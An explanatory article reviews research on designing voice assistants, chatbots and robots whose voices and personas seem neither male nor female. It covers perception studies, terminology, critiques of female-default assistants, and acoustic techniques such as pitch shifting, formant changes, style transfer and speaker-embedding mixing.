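# Designing computer agents and voices beyond male and female

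## What does it mean to design a machine's gender beyond male and female?

Researchers call machines that people talk to as they would to a person "agents". These include voice assistants, chatbots, robots and on-screen characters. Most agents have a name, voice or body that people take for a man's or a woman's. Critics say this reinforces stereotypes about women, and a growing number of designers are trying to build agents that seem neither male nor female.

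The companies behind the best-known assistants have tended to answer that their assistants have no gender. Apple's Siri used to respond to questions about its gender with a joke, quoted in *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025): "I am genderless. Like cacti. And certain species of fish." Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant also said they had no gender when Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) asked three assistants in April 2021 for *Alexa, Google, Siri*. Microsoft's Cortana called itself a "cloud of infinitesimal data computation", according to *Im a virtual assistant so I dont have pronouns* (Costa, 2023).

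Apple has since rebuilt Siri around a large language model. It released the new version, Siri AI, in September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). Siri AI is still meant to deny having a gender. Its leaked system prompt, which Cassinelli reprinted in *Read The Siri AI System Prompt For Yourself*, lists gender, emotions and a nationality among the things Siri does not have because it is software. Saleem, in *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It's A Software*, credits the analyst Max Weinbach with spotting the line.

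Voice assistants often have names and voices that suggest a woman. Siri is a Scandinavian woman's name, and Alexa is a common woman's name in English. Abercrombie and colleagues recorded in 2021 that Alexa came only with a female-sounding voice, Google Assistant had a female voice by default, and Siri's standard voice was female in 17 of 21 languages until Apple announced that users would pick one at set-up. Amazon wrote in its branding guidelines that Alexa had no gender identity, but called it "she" in the same sentence. The choice of voices has grown since then. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* reported that Apple's adjustable "Expressive Voice" had one male and one female option in the summer 2026 test version of Siri AI. By August, according to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026), users could adjust the pace and expressivity of seven American and four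 British voices.

Users seem to have judged an assistant's gender by its voice and name. Abercrombie and colleagues collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. For Siri, 81% of the pronouns were "she" or "her" and 11% were "it". For Alexa, 70% to 77% were "she" or "her", depending on the website. Only Google Assistant, the one without a human name, was mostly called "it". These counts are five years old and describe an earlier generation of products, but they show that denying that an assistant had a gender did little to change how users referred to it.

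### Intention, cues and perception

"The agent's gender" can mean the gender the designer intended, the gender cues the agent carries, or the gender the user perceives. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of experiments on humanlike robots, describes gendering as a two-step process. Designers may *encode* gender by giving a robot cues such as a name or a voice, and users *decode* it by attributing a gender to the robot. Users seem to do this even when designers encode nothing. The review's example is the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner to which people attribute a gender although nobody gave it any gender cues.

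*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) compared the gender that current chatbots were told to perform with the gender that users perceived. In October 2026, 1,060 US adults each had five three-minute text chats with a language model (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5). For each chat, the researchers gave the model a minimal instruction to perform at one of seven levels, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). The participant then rated the chat partner on the same scale. Ratings followed the instructions, though less strongly at the two ends of the scale. When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine" (3), the average rating was 2.73.

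That is a small lean of about a quarter of a step towards masculine, and individual ratings varied widely around it. The researchers also point out that a model told to be neither masculine nor feminine is not the same as a model given no instruction. Still, the average leaned masculine even though the designer's intention was explicit, the chatbot had no voice, and every participant knew it was an AI. Some individual ratings were much further from the intended gender. One participant rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, which made it sound "like my husband or brother".

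Designing a machine's gender beyond male and female means designing for how people perceive it. Designers control the cues but can only find out afterwards how people interpret them. In *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, a thesis on synthetic voices for robots, De Cet (2026) describes playing one such voice to a class of 37 students without telling them what it was for. Some heard it as masculine, some as feminine and some as something else. In a separate test, 180 people rated six voices designed to sound ambiguous in gender, and listeners consistently heard only three of them that way. De Cet concludes that ambiguity comes from how people hear and classify a sound and is not a property of the sound itself. That may be slightly too strong, since the same listeners did distinguish some voices from others, so something in the audio affected their judgments. But the finding does mean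 that nobody can certify a voice as ambiguous by looking at its pitch.

### Sex, gender and Butler's "doing"

Sex is usually defined by chromosomes, genitals and internal reproductive organs. Intersex people have anatomy that does not fit the typical definition of male or female, so even sex does not divide cleanly into two kinds. Gender is the set of roles, manners and expectations that a society attaches to people's bodies. In *Breaking the Binary*, De Cet, Obaid and Torre (2025) take this distinction from the feminist theorist Gayle Rubin, who argued that the traits people link to men and women come from culture and are not innate.

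A person's gender identity is their own sense of which gender they are, if any. For cisgender people, it matches the gender others assigned them at birth. Non-binary people have a gender that is not exclusively man or woman, which can mean both, neither, or something that shifts. Being non-binary neither implies nor follows from being intersex, which is about anatomy rather than identity.

A machine has no sexed body, upbringing or inner sense of self, so any gender it has must come from somewhere else. This is probably why papers in this field keep returning to the American philosopher Judith Butler. *Gender Trouble* (1990) argues that gender is something people do rather than something they have. People repeat ordinary acts, such as ways of speaking, dressing and moving, because those around them expect it, and after enough repetition the result looks like a natural fact about the person.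 Butler calls this "performative". The term does not mean that people are pretending or can choose a new gender at will, since the expectations come from outside and bind everyone. Drag is the standard example, because a performer who exaggerates femininity shows how much of everyday femininity consists of gestures that other people could copy.

Butler also argued that sex is as much a social construction as gender, and Perugia and Lisy agree. The point that matters for design does not depend on this claim. If gender lies in acts and in how other people interpret them, an agent can do gender without having one. In the chats that Fadaei and colleagues ran, models with feminine instructions wrote "aww" and "sweetie", while models with masculine instructions wrote short, direct replies. Participants treated such cues as signs of gender without having to believe that the software was a woman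 or a man. On this view, Siri's cactus joke is a single act, whereas users encounter its name and voice every time they speak to it.

Butler's theory does not fit assistants perfectly, because it describes people who live under social pressure to get gender right. An assistant is under no such pressure. Its designers choose its gendered acts, and the company copies them onto millions of devices.

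### Making gender less noticeable, or representing non-binary people

In their review, De Cet and colleagues proposed that a voice beyond male and female could keep people from gendering a robot, or could belong to a virtual character who represents a non-binary or transgender person. A year later, De Cet distinguished between these two uses, and the distinction makes most of the confusion in this field easier to follow.

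Someone who wants to reduce gendering succeeds if people stop assigning the agent a gender, or at least stop agreeing on one, and rely less on their beliefs about men and women. Someone who wants representation needs nearly the opposite. The agent's gender has to be noticeable so that non-binary people can recognise themselves in its voice or character. For example, a non-binary person who uses a device to talk because they cannot rely on their own speech may well want others to hear a non-binary person speaking, rather than a voice with no recognisable gender.

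Two earlier voices from the review's sample show the difference. In 2021 Tolmeijer and colleagues lowered a female voice from Google's speech software by three semitones and had 234 people judge it, 138 of them female and 96 male. Their experiment can show how listeners gender the voice, but not whether it represents non-binary people, because none appear among the listeners. In 2023 Danielescu and colleagues recorded a voice actor whose speech mixed masculine and feminine characteristics, built synthetic voices from the recordings, asked non-binary and transgender people for feedback, and revised the result. Of the 36 papers in the review, only theirs involved these groups in making the voice.

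A non-binary person's voice may not sound ambiguous. For example, a non-binary speaker may have a deep voice that every stranger takes for a man's. De Cet and colleagues therefore warn against equating ambiguity in a voice with a human identity.

One voice might still serve both purposes. De Cet admits to having more or less assumed that it would, but gave up the assumption when non-binary listeners rated a set of ambiguous voices lower than men and women did. Evidence for one aim therefore doesn't count as evidence for the other, and a paper that shows less gendering needs a separate study to support calling its voice "inclusive".

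### What researchers call these voices

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. To find out what researchers mean by their terms, De Cet and colleagues searched the two databases that hold most research on how people use computers, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, between December 2023 and January 2024. They found 778 records, which fell to 742 after they removed duplicates, 62 after they read the abstracts, and 38 after they read the full papers. Two of the team then coded eight of those papers, picked at random, to check that they agreed, and later dropped two more papers, leaving 36. They disagreed at first about which groups of people some studies had tested and what technology some voices used. They agreed completely on everything else, including the label for the voice and whether the paper defined it, so the counts of terms are among the more reliable results.

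Of the 36 papers, 32 used one of six terms. Nineteen used "gender-neutral", five "gender-ambiguous", three "androgynous", two "genderless", two "non-binary" and one "gender-free". Of the other four, two gave the voice no label and two studied *kawaii* voices, a high, soft, cute style from Japanese pop culture.

Only five of the 36 papers defined their term. Four of those used "gender-ambiguous" and one used "gender-free", so none of the 19 papers with a "gender-neutral" voice defined that phrase. This may be because the voice was not a main subject of the study in 16 of those 19, according to the review's coding. A typical case is a robotics experiment about gestures or persuasion, where the researchers needed the robot to talk and did not want its gender to interfere. In such studies, "neutral" describes how the researchers hoped people would hear the voice. Only about a third of all the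 papers checked how people perceived it.

Existing definitions differ. Lopatovska and colleagues call a voice ambiguous if people perceive it as neither clearly feminine nor clearly masculine, while Tolmeijer and colleagues call it ambiguous if different people would assign it different genders. A voice that leaves every listener unsure fits the first definition, but it could receive the same average rating as a voice that fits the second because half the audience confidently hears a man and half a woman. Yu and colleagues define "gender-free" speech more strictly, as speech whose gender humans cannot recognise.

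De Cet and colleagues sorted the terms into three groups and wrote a definition for each, paraphrased here with the number of papers that used the terms:

| Terms | Papers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-ambiguous, androgynous | 8 | Blends masculine and feminine characteristics, so that listeners find it hard to tell the speaker's gender from the voice |
| Gender-neutral, genderless, gender-free | 22 | Aims to avoid masculine and feminine characteristics and to lean towards neither |
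| Non-binary | 2 | Has elements of feminine voices, masculine voices, both or neither, and has more to do with someone's identity than with the sound |

The definitions describe different kinds of things. "Neutral" refers to the designer's aim, "ambiguous" largely to what listeners can make out, and "non-binary" to whom the voice belongs to or represents. The reviewers recommend "gender-ambiguous" as the general term because they doubt that anyone can remove gender from a voice entirely and because "androgynous" suggests physical appearance. A drawback is that the term also covers voices designed to represent non-binary people, a use De Cet later argued against.

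The sample is also limited to English-language papers from two databases, and it closed in January 2024, before the chatbots tested by Fadaei and colleagues existed.

From here on, *gender-neutral* means that an agent or voice is intended to have no masculine or feminine cues. *Gender-ambiguous* means that listeners cannot readily tell whether a voice is male or female, or disagree about which it is. *Non-binary* refers to people, and to voices made to represent them. *Gender-expansive* means open to more than two genders, and applies to designs, survey answer options and, in some studies, people who are not cisgender. Where researchers called a voice neutral or ambiguous without asking listeners about it, the word describes only what they intended.

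## Why are most assistants given a male or female voice, and who objects?

People in the voice industry and their critics explain the use of male and female voices differently. *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference for Female Gendered Voice Assistants* (2019), an article on the trade site Voicebot, listed the explanations then in circulation: customers liked the chosen voice best in tests, it suited the brand, or the people choosing it were sexist. The research it reported found that American consumers preferred female voices, which makes the first explanation plausible but doesn't show that any company chose a voice for that reason. The article also quoted a tweet by Dag Kittlaus, a co-founder of Siri, who responded to the charge of sexism that "Siri was genderless from the beginning", with male defaults in some countries and female ones in others. The Independent's *Siri has got a new,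 less gendered voice* likewise reported that Apple used to set the voice's gender by country. Every default Kittlaus described was still a man's or a woman's voice.

Companies may also expect a conventional voice to make people more willing to accept a new product. Fox 29's *Meet Q, the first genderless voice assistant* reported that banking and insurance apps get male voices, for authority, and assistants such as Alexa get female ones, for service, because companies believe this makes people more comfortable. The report covered a campaign against the practice, but some research is consistent with its account. De Cet and colleagues cite studies that link gendering an agent to better attitudes towards it, more trust and greater acceptance. Chris Mayhorn, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, told National Geographic about a study in which participants trusted a female voice more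 for advice about medication and found female voices more benevolent.

The preference for female voices may be weaker than it first appears. *Creating Inclusive Voices for the 21st Century* (Danielescu, Horowit-Hendler and colleagues) reports a survey of 1,010 people in which 23% to 36% had no preference. Men strongly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one. A preference test also can't easily separate what people like from what they are used to, and by 2019 iPhone owners had been hearing Siri for eight years.

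### Recordings of men and women

Text-to-speech software learns to speak from recordings, so the available recordings limit which voices are easy to build. *LibriTTS* (2019) describes LJ Speech, a free collection of audiobooks read by one non-professional speaker, as one of several that developers often use to build single-speaker voices. Zandie, Mahoor and colleagues (2021) released *RyanSpeech*, more than ten hours of conversational speech by one professional male voice actor, because the public collections were often noisy, mixed several speakers or lacked good male speech. A voice trained on either collection sounds much like the person who recorded it. Mainstream speech software relies mostly on binary, cisgender speech, according to *An inclusive approach to creating a palette of synthetic voices* (Székely and Hope, 2024).

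Recordings of transgender and queer speakers are still scarce. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026), in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, report that almost none of the speakers in Common Voice, a widely used speech dataset, are transgender. They found only two datasets that explicitly included queer speakers, and only one, with 14 voices, was suitable for their test.

But the shortage may no longer be much of an excuse, because newer software can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio without further training on that speaker (zero-shot text-to-speech). Francis and colleagues tried six such systems on gender-expansive speakers and on speakers they assumed to be mostly cisgender. Sixteen listeners rated each copy's resemblance to the original from 0 to 100. Two systems copied the gender-expansive speakers worse, one by a wide margin (40 points against 59). Three copied them slightly better, the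 best scoring 75 against 68, and one showed no clear difference. The listening test used only four speakers from each group, and the two groups came from different datasets, so differences in the recordings could explain some of these results. Still, a company in 2026 could probably make a fair copy of a willing non-binary speaker's voice from ten seconds of audio.

Francis and colleagues warn that a large public collection of labelled transgender voices could expose the speakers and invite abuse, and they want the communities concerned to help run any such project.

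### Stereotyping a computer by its voice

People respond differently to a computer depending on whether its voice is male or female, and Nass, Moon and Green (1997) provided the classic early evidence. Their 40 participants used computers whose only hint of gender was a male or female voice, and the researchers did not mislead anyone about where the voices came from. One computer tutored each participant on "computers and technology" and "love and relationships". Another computer, with a different voice, then praised the tutor's performance.

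The researchers tested three gender stereotypes and found that participants applied all three to computers. For example, they found praise more convincing from a male-voiced computer, and rated a female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and less informative about technology than a male-voiced one. When asked afterwards, participants said the voice had made no difference and that it would be ludicrous to stereotype a computer.

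That study had only forty participants and is almost thirty years old. In September 2024, Jones and Zellou published an updated version, *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, with 85 American undergraduates, 61 women and 24 men. An app using commercial Amazon voices taught them ten facts on each of the two topics from the earlier study. The students then took a memory test and rated the app's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability. The voice's gender had no significant effect on any of these measures, but students rated Spanish-accented voices as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful.

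The students judged the app by its voice, but not by the voice's gender. It is hard to say why. Attitudes may have changed, the 1997 sample may have exaggerated the effect, or people may not react to an app on a screen as they did to a talking computer in the 1990s. Jones and Zellou left out the second computer that praised the tutor, so they retested only the stereotype about topics. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which users found a female-voiced assistant more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one. People do stereotype by voice, but less reliably than the 1997 result suggests.

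### UNESCO and the obliging assistant

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made the best-known case against female assistants in *I'd Blush if I Could*, a report it published with the EQUALS coalition in May 2019. The title was Siri's old reply to a user who called it a bitch. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", according to EQUALS's page of the same name (2019). Siri no longer flirted but still didn't object to the insult, and EQUALS considered it just as submissive as before.

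Most assistants had a woman's name, voice and personality, according to a UNESCO announcement reprinted by the GCED Clearinghouse. These assistants obey every command, however rudely the user gives it, and tolerate abuse. UNESCO concluded that people who give orders to such a machine every day learn to expect the same service and tolerance from women. Saniye Gülser Corat, then its director for gender equality, said in UN News' *Are robots sexist?* that this "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices" and gives women a model of how to respond. UNESCO attributed the design to the small share of women among the people building the technology, who were 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. It advised companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage gendered insults.

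UNESCO had evidence for some of these steps. Anyone could check the assistants' names and replies, and Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* reported a conservative estimate that 5% of interactions with assistants were sexually explicit. But UNESCO inferred the most important step, that how people treat assistants affects how they treat women. Later writers have sometimes treated this inference as a finding. Danielescu and colleagues, for instance, cite the report as showing that all-female assistants encourage bad behaviour towards "real people".

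Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit a partner who cooperates. Each partner was labelled as human or AI and given a gender. Participants exploited partners labelled female and distrusted partners labelled male, to much the same degree whether the partner was labelled human or AI. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), they exploited the "female" AI even more than the "female" humans.

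In October 2026, Bhutia's *AI Gender Bias* reported a similar pattern in pay. Researchers at the University of Limerick had 189 people work with AI assistants in a virtual-reality office and then divide money between themselves and the assistants. Participants paid a male-looking assistant 10.25% more than a female-looking one running on the same technology, although they said they did not care about the assistants' gender.

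In both experiments, people applied habits from human life to machines. UNESCO's claim depends on the reverse, that people carry habits from machines into human life, which neither experiment tested. The worry about harm to women is reasonable, but nobody has measured that harm. To do so, someone would have to measure how people treat women before and after living with a female assistant, and compare them with people whose assistant had some other voice.

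### Leaving non-binary people out

The other objection is that people who are neither men nor women can choose only between men's and women's voices. This objection holds even if female assistants have no effect on how anyone treats women. D&AD's *Meet Q, The Genderless Voice*, an awards entry, complained that technology was "stuck in the past" with two options while countries were starting to recognise a third gender. Many products did not offer even two. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants had only a female voice.

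The exclusion is well documented, since researchers can count missing voices and Francis and colleagues counted missing recordings. The harm it does has mostly been argued rather than measured. De Cet and colleagues write that people who do not fit the binary "may feel more represented and included" if they have another option, which is a hypothesis about feelings.

The two objections also call for different remedies. Making users choose between a man's and a woman's voice removes the female default but still offers no non-binary voice. If a company adds a non-binary voice but keeps a woman's voice as the default, it does little to address UNESCO's complaint, because many users will never open the list of voices.

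### From female defaults to voices on request

The advertising agency Virtue and Copenhagen Pride made Q, which they called the world's first genderless voice, and released it two months before the UNESCO report. According to the timeline the makers submitted to the awards archive Love the Work, they launched it on 11 March 2019 at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. They had recorded about two dozen transgender and non-binary people and tested versions of the voice on 4,600 listeners. In their press release, quoted in It's Nice That's *Q is the world's first genderless voice* (2019), they raised both objections: gendered voices "perpetuate harmful gender stereotypes" and exclude non-binary people. Q had a website, a launch film and a lot of press coverage, and was later shown in museums, but it was a demonstration that nobody could yet install on a phone.

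Accenture Labs, the research arm of a consulting firm, and the Edinburgh speech company CereProc released Sam, a non-binary voice, in 2020. In PinkNews' *Worlds' first non-binary voice assistant is here* (2020), published that December, an Accenture director said that earlier gender-neutral voices had been samples, whereas developers could build Sam into any software and have it read out any text. Accenture also open-sourced material for Sam. In Accenture's *Building non binary voice assistants* (2021), the presenters said that intonation and speech patterns, as well as pitch, set the voice apart. Sam is the voice Danielescu and colleagues described in their 2023 paper.

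Apple began letting users choose Siri's voice at set-up with iOS 14.5 in 2021, according to Engadget's *Apple will give Siri a less gendered voice option in iOS 15.4*. In early 2022 it added a fifth American voice, recorded by a member of the LGBTQ+ community. Journalists called the voice "less gendered", and PCWorld found it hard to place as male or female. Apple did not mention gender in its statement, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 15.4 adds new Siri voice for American users* reprinted. It offered users "a voice that speaks to them" and labelled the new option Voice 5 in the menu. No other language had as many voices at the time, so any gain in inclusion went first to speakers of American English.

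By late 2026 the menus were longer, and users could adjust more features of the voices, such as the pace of Siri's. Google added 66 regional voices to its assistant, Gemini, in November, but users still picked from a list. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch*, reported on 24 November that the code of Google's app contained an unreleased "Create a voice" button and a box with the prompt "Describe how Gemini should sound". Google may never release it. In July the same site had found sliders for Gemini's speed, energy, warmth and formality, and those never reached users. But since September, developers have been able to use Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS to generate a new voice from a written description in more than 100 languages and dialects.

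A text box could replace the menu of male and female voices, because users could ask for a voice that sounds like neither a man nor a woman. The software might not produce one, though. Many users would also describe an accent or a mood without mentioning gender, and the software would then have to choose the voice's gender for them.

### Commercial voices and AI managers in 2026

ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, displays many voices made from written descriptions. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examines the ones advertised with words such as "flirty" and "temptress". The company had split its categories evenly between male and female voices. In an initial search, the researchers found only one gender-neutral voice, "The abyssal echo", which represented an ageless, androgynous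 being rather than a human.

The researchers then played the most popular male and female voices from several categories, ten in all, to 120 men and women in the United States and Canada. For each clip, listeners chose three adjectives from a list of 36. They more often described male voices with positive and dominant words, and female voices with submissive and sexual ones. Part of this came from the scripts, so the researchers also had the flirtatious voices read a neutral passage. Sexual words then fell from 46% to 18% of the choices for the male voices, but only from 57% to 36% for the female ones. The female voices' flirtatiousness came more from the sound itself, perhaps from the breathiness and sighs. All three written descriptions behind those voices included the word "breathy".

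These ten voices show that written descriptions don't by themselves move voice design beyond male and female. The descriptions in this study specified "male" or "female", and the software produced stock versions of each. The voices don't represent the whole market, since they all came from one company and most were chosen because they were sexualised.

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,505 people on AI in a position of authority. Participants solved a visual puzzle together online, and an "AI manager" supposedly chose the best player to receive a bonus, though the choice was actually random. In the first experiment, participants read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager". The manager's gender made no significant difference to how they rated its fairness, competence,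 trustworthiness or leadership, or to whether they wanted to work with it.

The second experiment replaced the description with a face. The researchers made the faces by repeatedly showing 152 other people pairs of blurry images, asking which looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman, and averaging the images they chose. They then averaged the male and female faces to make the gender-ambiguous ones. Participants now rated managers they saw as feminine as more competent and trustworthy than managers they saw as masculine. Ratings for managers they saw as ambiguous fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

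This bias was small, and the researchers had not expected it to run against the masculine managers. Whether participants had won the bonus mattered far more, and among those who lost, the manager's perceived gender made almost no difference. In an earlier study, Cui and Yasseri found that people judged female AI managers more harshly after bad news. So a face seems to make gender matter, but studies differ on which gender it favours. Averaging a man's and a woman's face also did not reliably produce a manager without a gender. Some participants saw the "neutral" face as male, some as female and some as equally both.

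## How is a voice made that does not sound clearly male or female?

Listeners judge a speaker's gender from several features of the voice, and software can change most of them. The best known is pitch, which depends on how many times the vocal folds open and close each second. This rate is called the fundamental frequency (F0). In their review of 36 papers, De Cet and colleagues give a masculine range of about 80 to 165 hertz (Hz) and a feminine range of about 145 to 275 Hz. Designers have often aimed for the overlap, from 145 to 165 Hz.

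A pitch where the male and female ranges overlap is still unusual for either group. *Nonbinary American English speakers encode gender in vowel acoustics* (Hope, Ward and Lilley, 2023) cites average pitches of 107 to 132 Hz for men and 196 to 224 Hz for women. A voice at 155 Hz is therefore high for a man and low for a woman, and listeners can use its other features to decide which they are hearing.

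Resonance is probably the most important of those features. The throat and mouth form a tube, and the air in it resonates at certain frequencies, called formants. A longer tube has lower formants with less space between them. Men have longer vocal tracts on average, so their formants tend to be lower. In a simple tube, the spacing between neighbouring formants (ΔF) depends only on the speed of sound (c) and the length of the tube (L), so researchers can estimate the length from a recording:

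L = c / (2 × ΔF)

Székely and Hope use 34,000 centimetres per second for c, the speed of sound in warm, moist air. Formants 1,000 Hz apart then imply a vocal tract 17 cm long, and formants 1,133 Hz apart imply one of 15 cm. Speakers can shorten the tract by spreading their lips and lengthen it by lowering the larynx, so anatomy alone doesn't determine the result. Speech therapists teach some transfeminine clients to spread their lips to shorten the tract.

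Smaller cues also affect whether a voice sounds male or female. Women tend to pronounce *s* with more high-frequency energy than men, and breathiness can make a voice sound more feminine. Speaking style matters too, including intonation, pauses, speed and how much the pitch varies within a sentence.

It is hard to say how much each cue contributes. Hope and colleagues cite research by Leung, Oates and Chan in which pitch (F0) accounted for 41.6% of listeners' ratings of gender. In a 2012 experiment, Pernet and Belin blended syllables from male and female speakers while holding either the pitch or the timbre constant. Timbre is what distinguishes two voices at the same pitch, and it depends largely on formants. Listeners could tell gender from timbre alone, and used pitch only when the timbre was ambiguous. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because high pitch and high formants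 usually occur together in real voices, so some of the 41.6% may be due to formants.

Changing a voice's pitch leaves many other cues to the speaker's gender in place. A man's voice raised to 155 Hz can keep his formants, his pronunciation of *s* and his intonation.

### Different listeners use different cues

In *Gender expansive listeners utilize a non-binary, multidimensional conception of gender*, Hope and Lilley (2022) asked people of all genders to rate themselves and a set of voices on separate scales for masculine, feminine and "other" gender. A listener could therefore rate one voice high on two scales or low on all three.

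Hope and colleagues found that cisgender listeners changed their ratings when only the pitch (F0) changed, while gender-expansive listeners also needed information about the vocal tract before their ratings shifted significantly. De Cet and colleagues, summarising the study in *Hearing Ambiguity*, report that gender-expansive listeners also started from a more neutral baseline, and that both they and women were less inclined to sort voices into male and female. A designer who changes only the pitch may therefore produce a voice that sounds ambiguous to cisgender listeners but not to the gender-expansive listeners it is often meant to include.

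*Voice gender diversity*, a review from October 2025, covers several studies in which transgender and non-binary listeners heard voices differently from cisgender listeners, and several in which the two groups gave similar ratings. The speaker may matter too. In *Can acoustic measurements predict gender perception in the voice?*, every group of judges relied on more acoustic features when the speaker was transgender or non-binary.

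Non-binary speakers' voices vary too much acoustically to give designers a formula to copy. Hope and colleagues recorded 13 non-binary Americans reading 400 sentences each. Their average pitch was 169 Hz, close to the overlap between male and female ranges, but individual averages ran from 118 to 224 Hz. The speakers with the lowest and highest averages were both transmasculine, and pitch had no significant relationship with how masculine, feminine or "other" the speakers considered themselves.

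The researchers did find relationships between vowels and how speakers rated their gender. For example, speakers who rated their female identity higher tended to have a higher second formant in the vowel *o*, which they can produce by moving the tongue forward. But the study compared 21 acoustic measures with six ratings of gender. Of these 126 comparisons, 11 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six. Because the study also had only 13 speakers, its results justify looking at vowels more closely but are too weak to guide the design of a voice.

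### Shifting the pitch

The simplest method is to raise or lower the pitch of an existing voice. Musicians divide an octave, which is a doubling of frequency, into twelve equal steps called semitones. To shift a voice by n semitones, software multiplies its fundamental frequency (F0) by 2^(n/12), with n negative for a downward shift. Lowering a woman's voice by three semitones multiplies its F0 by about 0.84, which would take it from 190 Hz to about 160 Hz.

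Pitch-shifting software takes a recorded or synthetic voice and produces the same speech at a new pitch. Slowing a recording down lowers its formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) along with its pitch, but most pitch-shifting software tries to keep the formants unchanged. A woman's voice shifted down this way keeps its resonance and intonation at a lower pitch.

Altering an existing voice is a popular method because it takes little work. In De Cet and colleagues' review, nine papers customised an artificial voice and six altered a human one, often by changing little besides the pitch. Parviainen and Søndergaard, for instance, lowered a feminine voice from 168 to 153 Hz, or about one and a half semitones.

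Lowering the pitch of a female voice sometimes makes its gender ambiguous. De Cet and colleagues report that when Tolmeijer and colleagues lowered Google's female voice by three semitones, listeners heard it as male 58% of the time and female 42%. Torre and colleagues lowered "Kendra", a feminine Amazon voice, to about 135 Hz, and the result was one of the three voices that De Cet's 180 listeners found most ambiguous.

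Raising the pitch of a male voice did not make it sound gender-ambiguous in a test by Koutsogiannaki, Mc Dowall and Agiomyrgiannakis (2024), reported in *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices*. They raised the pitch of a synthetic male voice called James by four semitones, from 132 Hz to about 166 Hz. Listeners classified the result as male about as often as they did ordinary male voices.

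One possible explanation is how far each team moved the pitch. Torre and colleagues took a feminine voice past the overlap and well into the masculine range, where the low pitch could offset the remaining feminine cues. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues stopped near the boundary, so James had a borderline pitch but was otherwise still masculine. If this is right, the pitch that makes a voice ambiguous depends on the voice the designer starts with. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies used different voices and questions.

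Large shifts distort the sound of a voice. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues point out that deep male voices need the largest shifts and so lose the most quality.

Some engineers change the formants as well as the pitch and use software to choose the settings. Rizhinashvili and colleagues altered both in fixed steps and used the certainty of an automatic gender classifier to pick the best combination. In 2023, Kuch and colleagues applied a filter based on this work to human and synthetic voices. Twenty listeners rated both kinds of voice as less humanlike with the filter, but they rated the filtered human voices as more humanlike than the unfiltered synthetic ones.

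### How Q was made

Pitch was also central to Q, the "genderless" voice from 2019. According to De Cet and colleagues, its makers raised a masculine voice to 160 Hz. The makers said they recorded transgender and non-binary people and tested several versions on listeners. Both accounts can be true if the makers recorded many people and then altered the voice that worked best.

Q's listening tests may have mattered more than its 160 Hz pitch. James ended up at nearly the same pitch and still sounded male. Q's makers could compare several candidates and keep one that listeners disagreed about, whereas a researcher who shifts a single voice to 160 Hz has no other candidate to choose if it still sounds clearly male or female.

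### Moving a feminine speaking style into a male voice

Koutsogiannaki and colleagues used James to test whether speaking style could make a voice sound neither clearly male nor clearly female, which pitch shifting had not done. They took the idea from research on non-binary speakers, some of whom combine a narrow pitch range, more typical of men, with rising intonation at the ends of phrases, more typical of women.

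The researchers used voice conversion, software that replaces one speaker's timbre with another's and keeps the words, timing and intonation. Bella, a synthetic female voice from Microsoft, read five transport announcements. The software then gave Bella's speech the timbre of James or of a second male voice, Taylor, using a model that needs about 20 minutes of the target speaker's audio. They then raised the pitch by four semitones for James and three for Taylor, which brought both to about 166 Hz. For comparison, they had James and Taylor read the same announcements in their own style and raised the pitch by the same amounts.

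Thirty-five listeners of 16 nationalities heard the two sets of voices at least five days apart and classified each speaker as male or female. When James had Bella's speaking style, listeners no longer classified him as they did either the ordinary male voices or the ordinary female ones. Taylor, whose natural voice was higher, became somewhat ambiguous with pitch shifting alone and significantly more ambiguous when the style changed too.

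The listeners disagreed with one another more about the restyled voices, but they were no less confident in their own answers. They rated the sound quality of both restyled voices at 3.8 out of 5, 0.6 points below the original Taylor and 0.3 below the original James.

This is reasonable evidence that style matters, but the experiment used only two male voices. Voice conversion can also leave traces of the source speaker's timbre. Some of the ambiguity may therefore have come from Bella's resonance, and the listening tests can't separate that from the effect of her intonation.

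### Mixing a man's voice and a woman's

Modern text-to-speech software can change many features of a voice at once. A system trained on many speakers represents each one with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about that person's voice. The software combines the embedding with the text to produce speech in that voice. Engineers can also give it an embedding that does not correspond to any real person.

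To mix two speakers, they take a feminine speaker's embedding z_f and a masculine speaker's embedding z_m, and choose a weight a between 0 and 1:

z = a × z_f + (1 − a) × z_m

The software produces the woman's voice at a = 1 and the man's at a = 0. At a = 0.5, every number in the list is halfway between the woman's value and the man's, so the voice draws its pitch, resonance and perhaps some of its style from both people.

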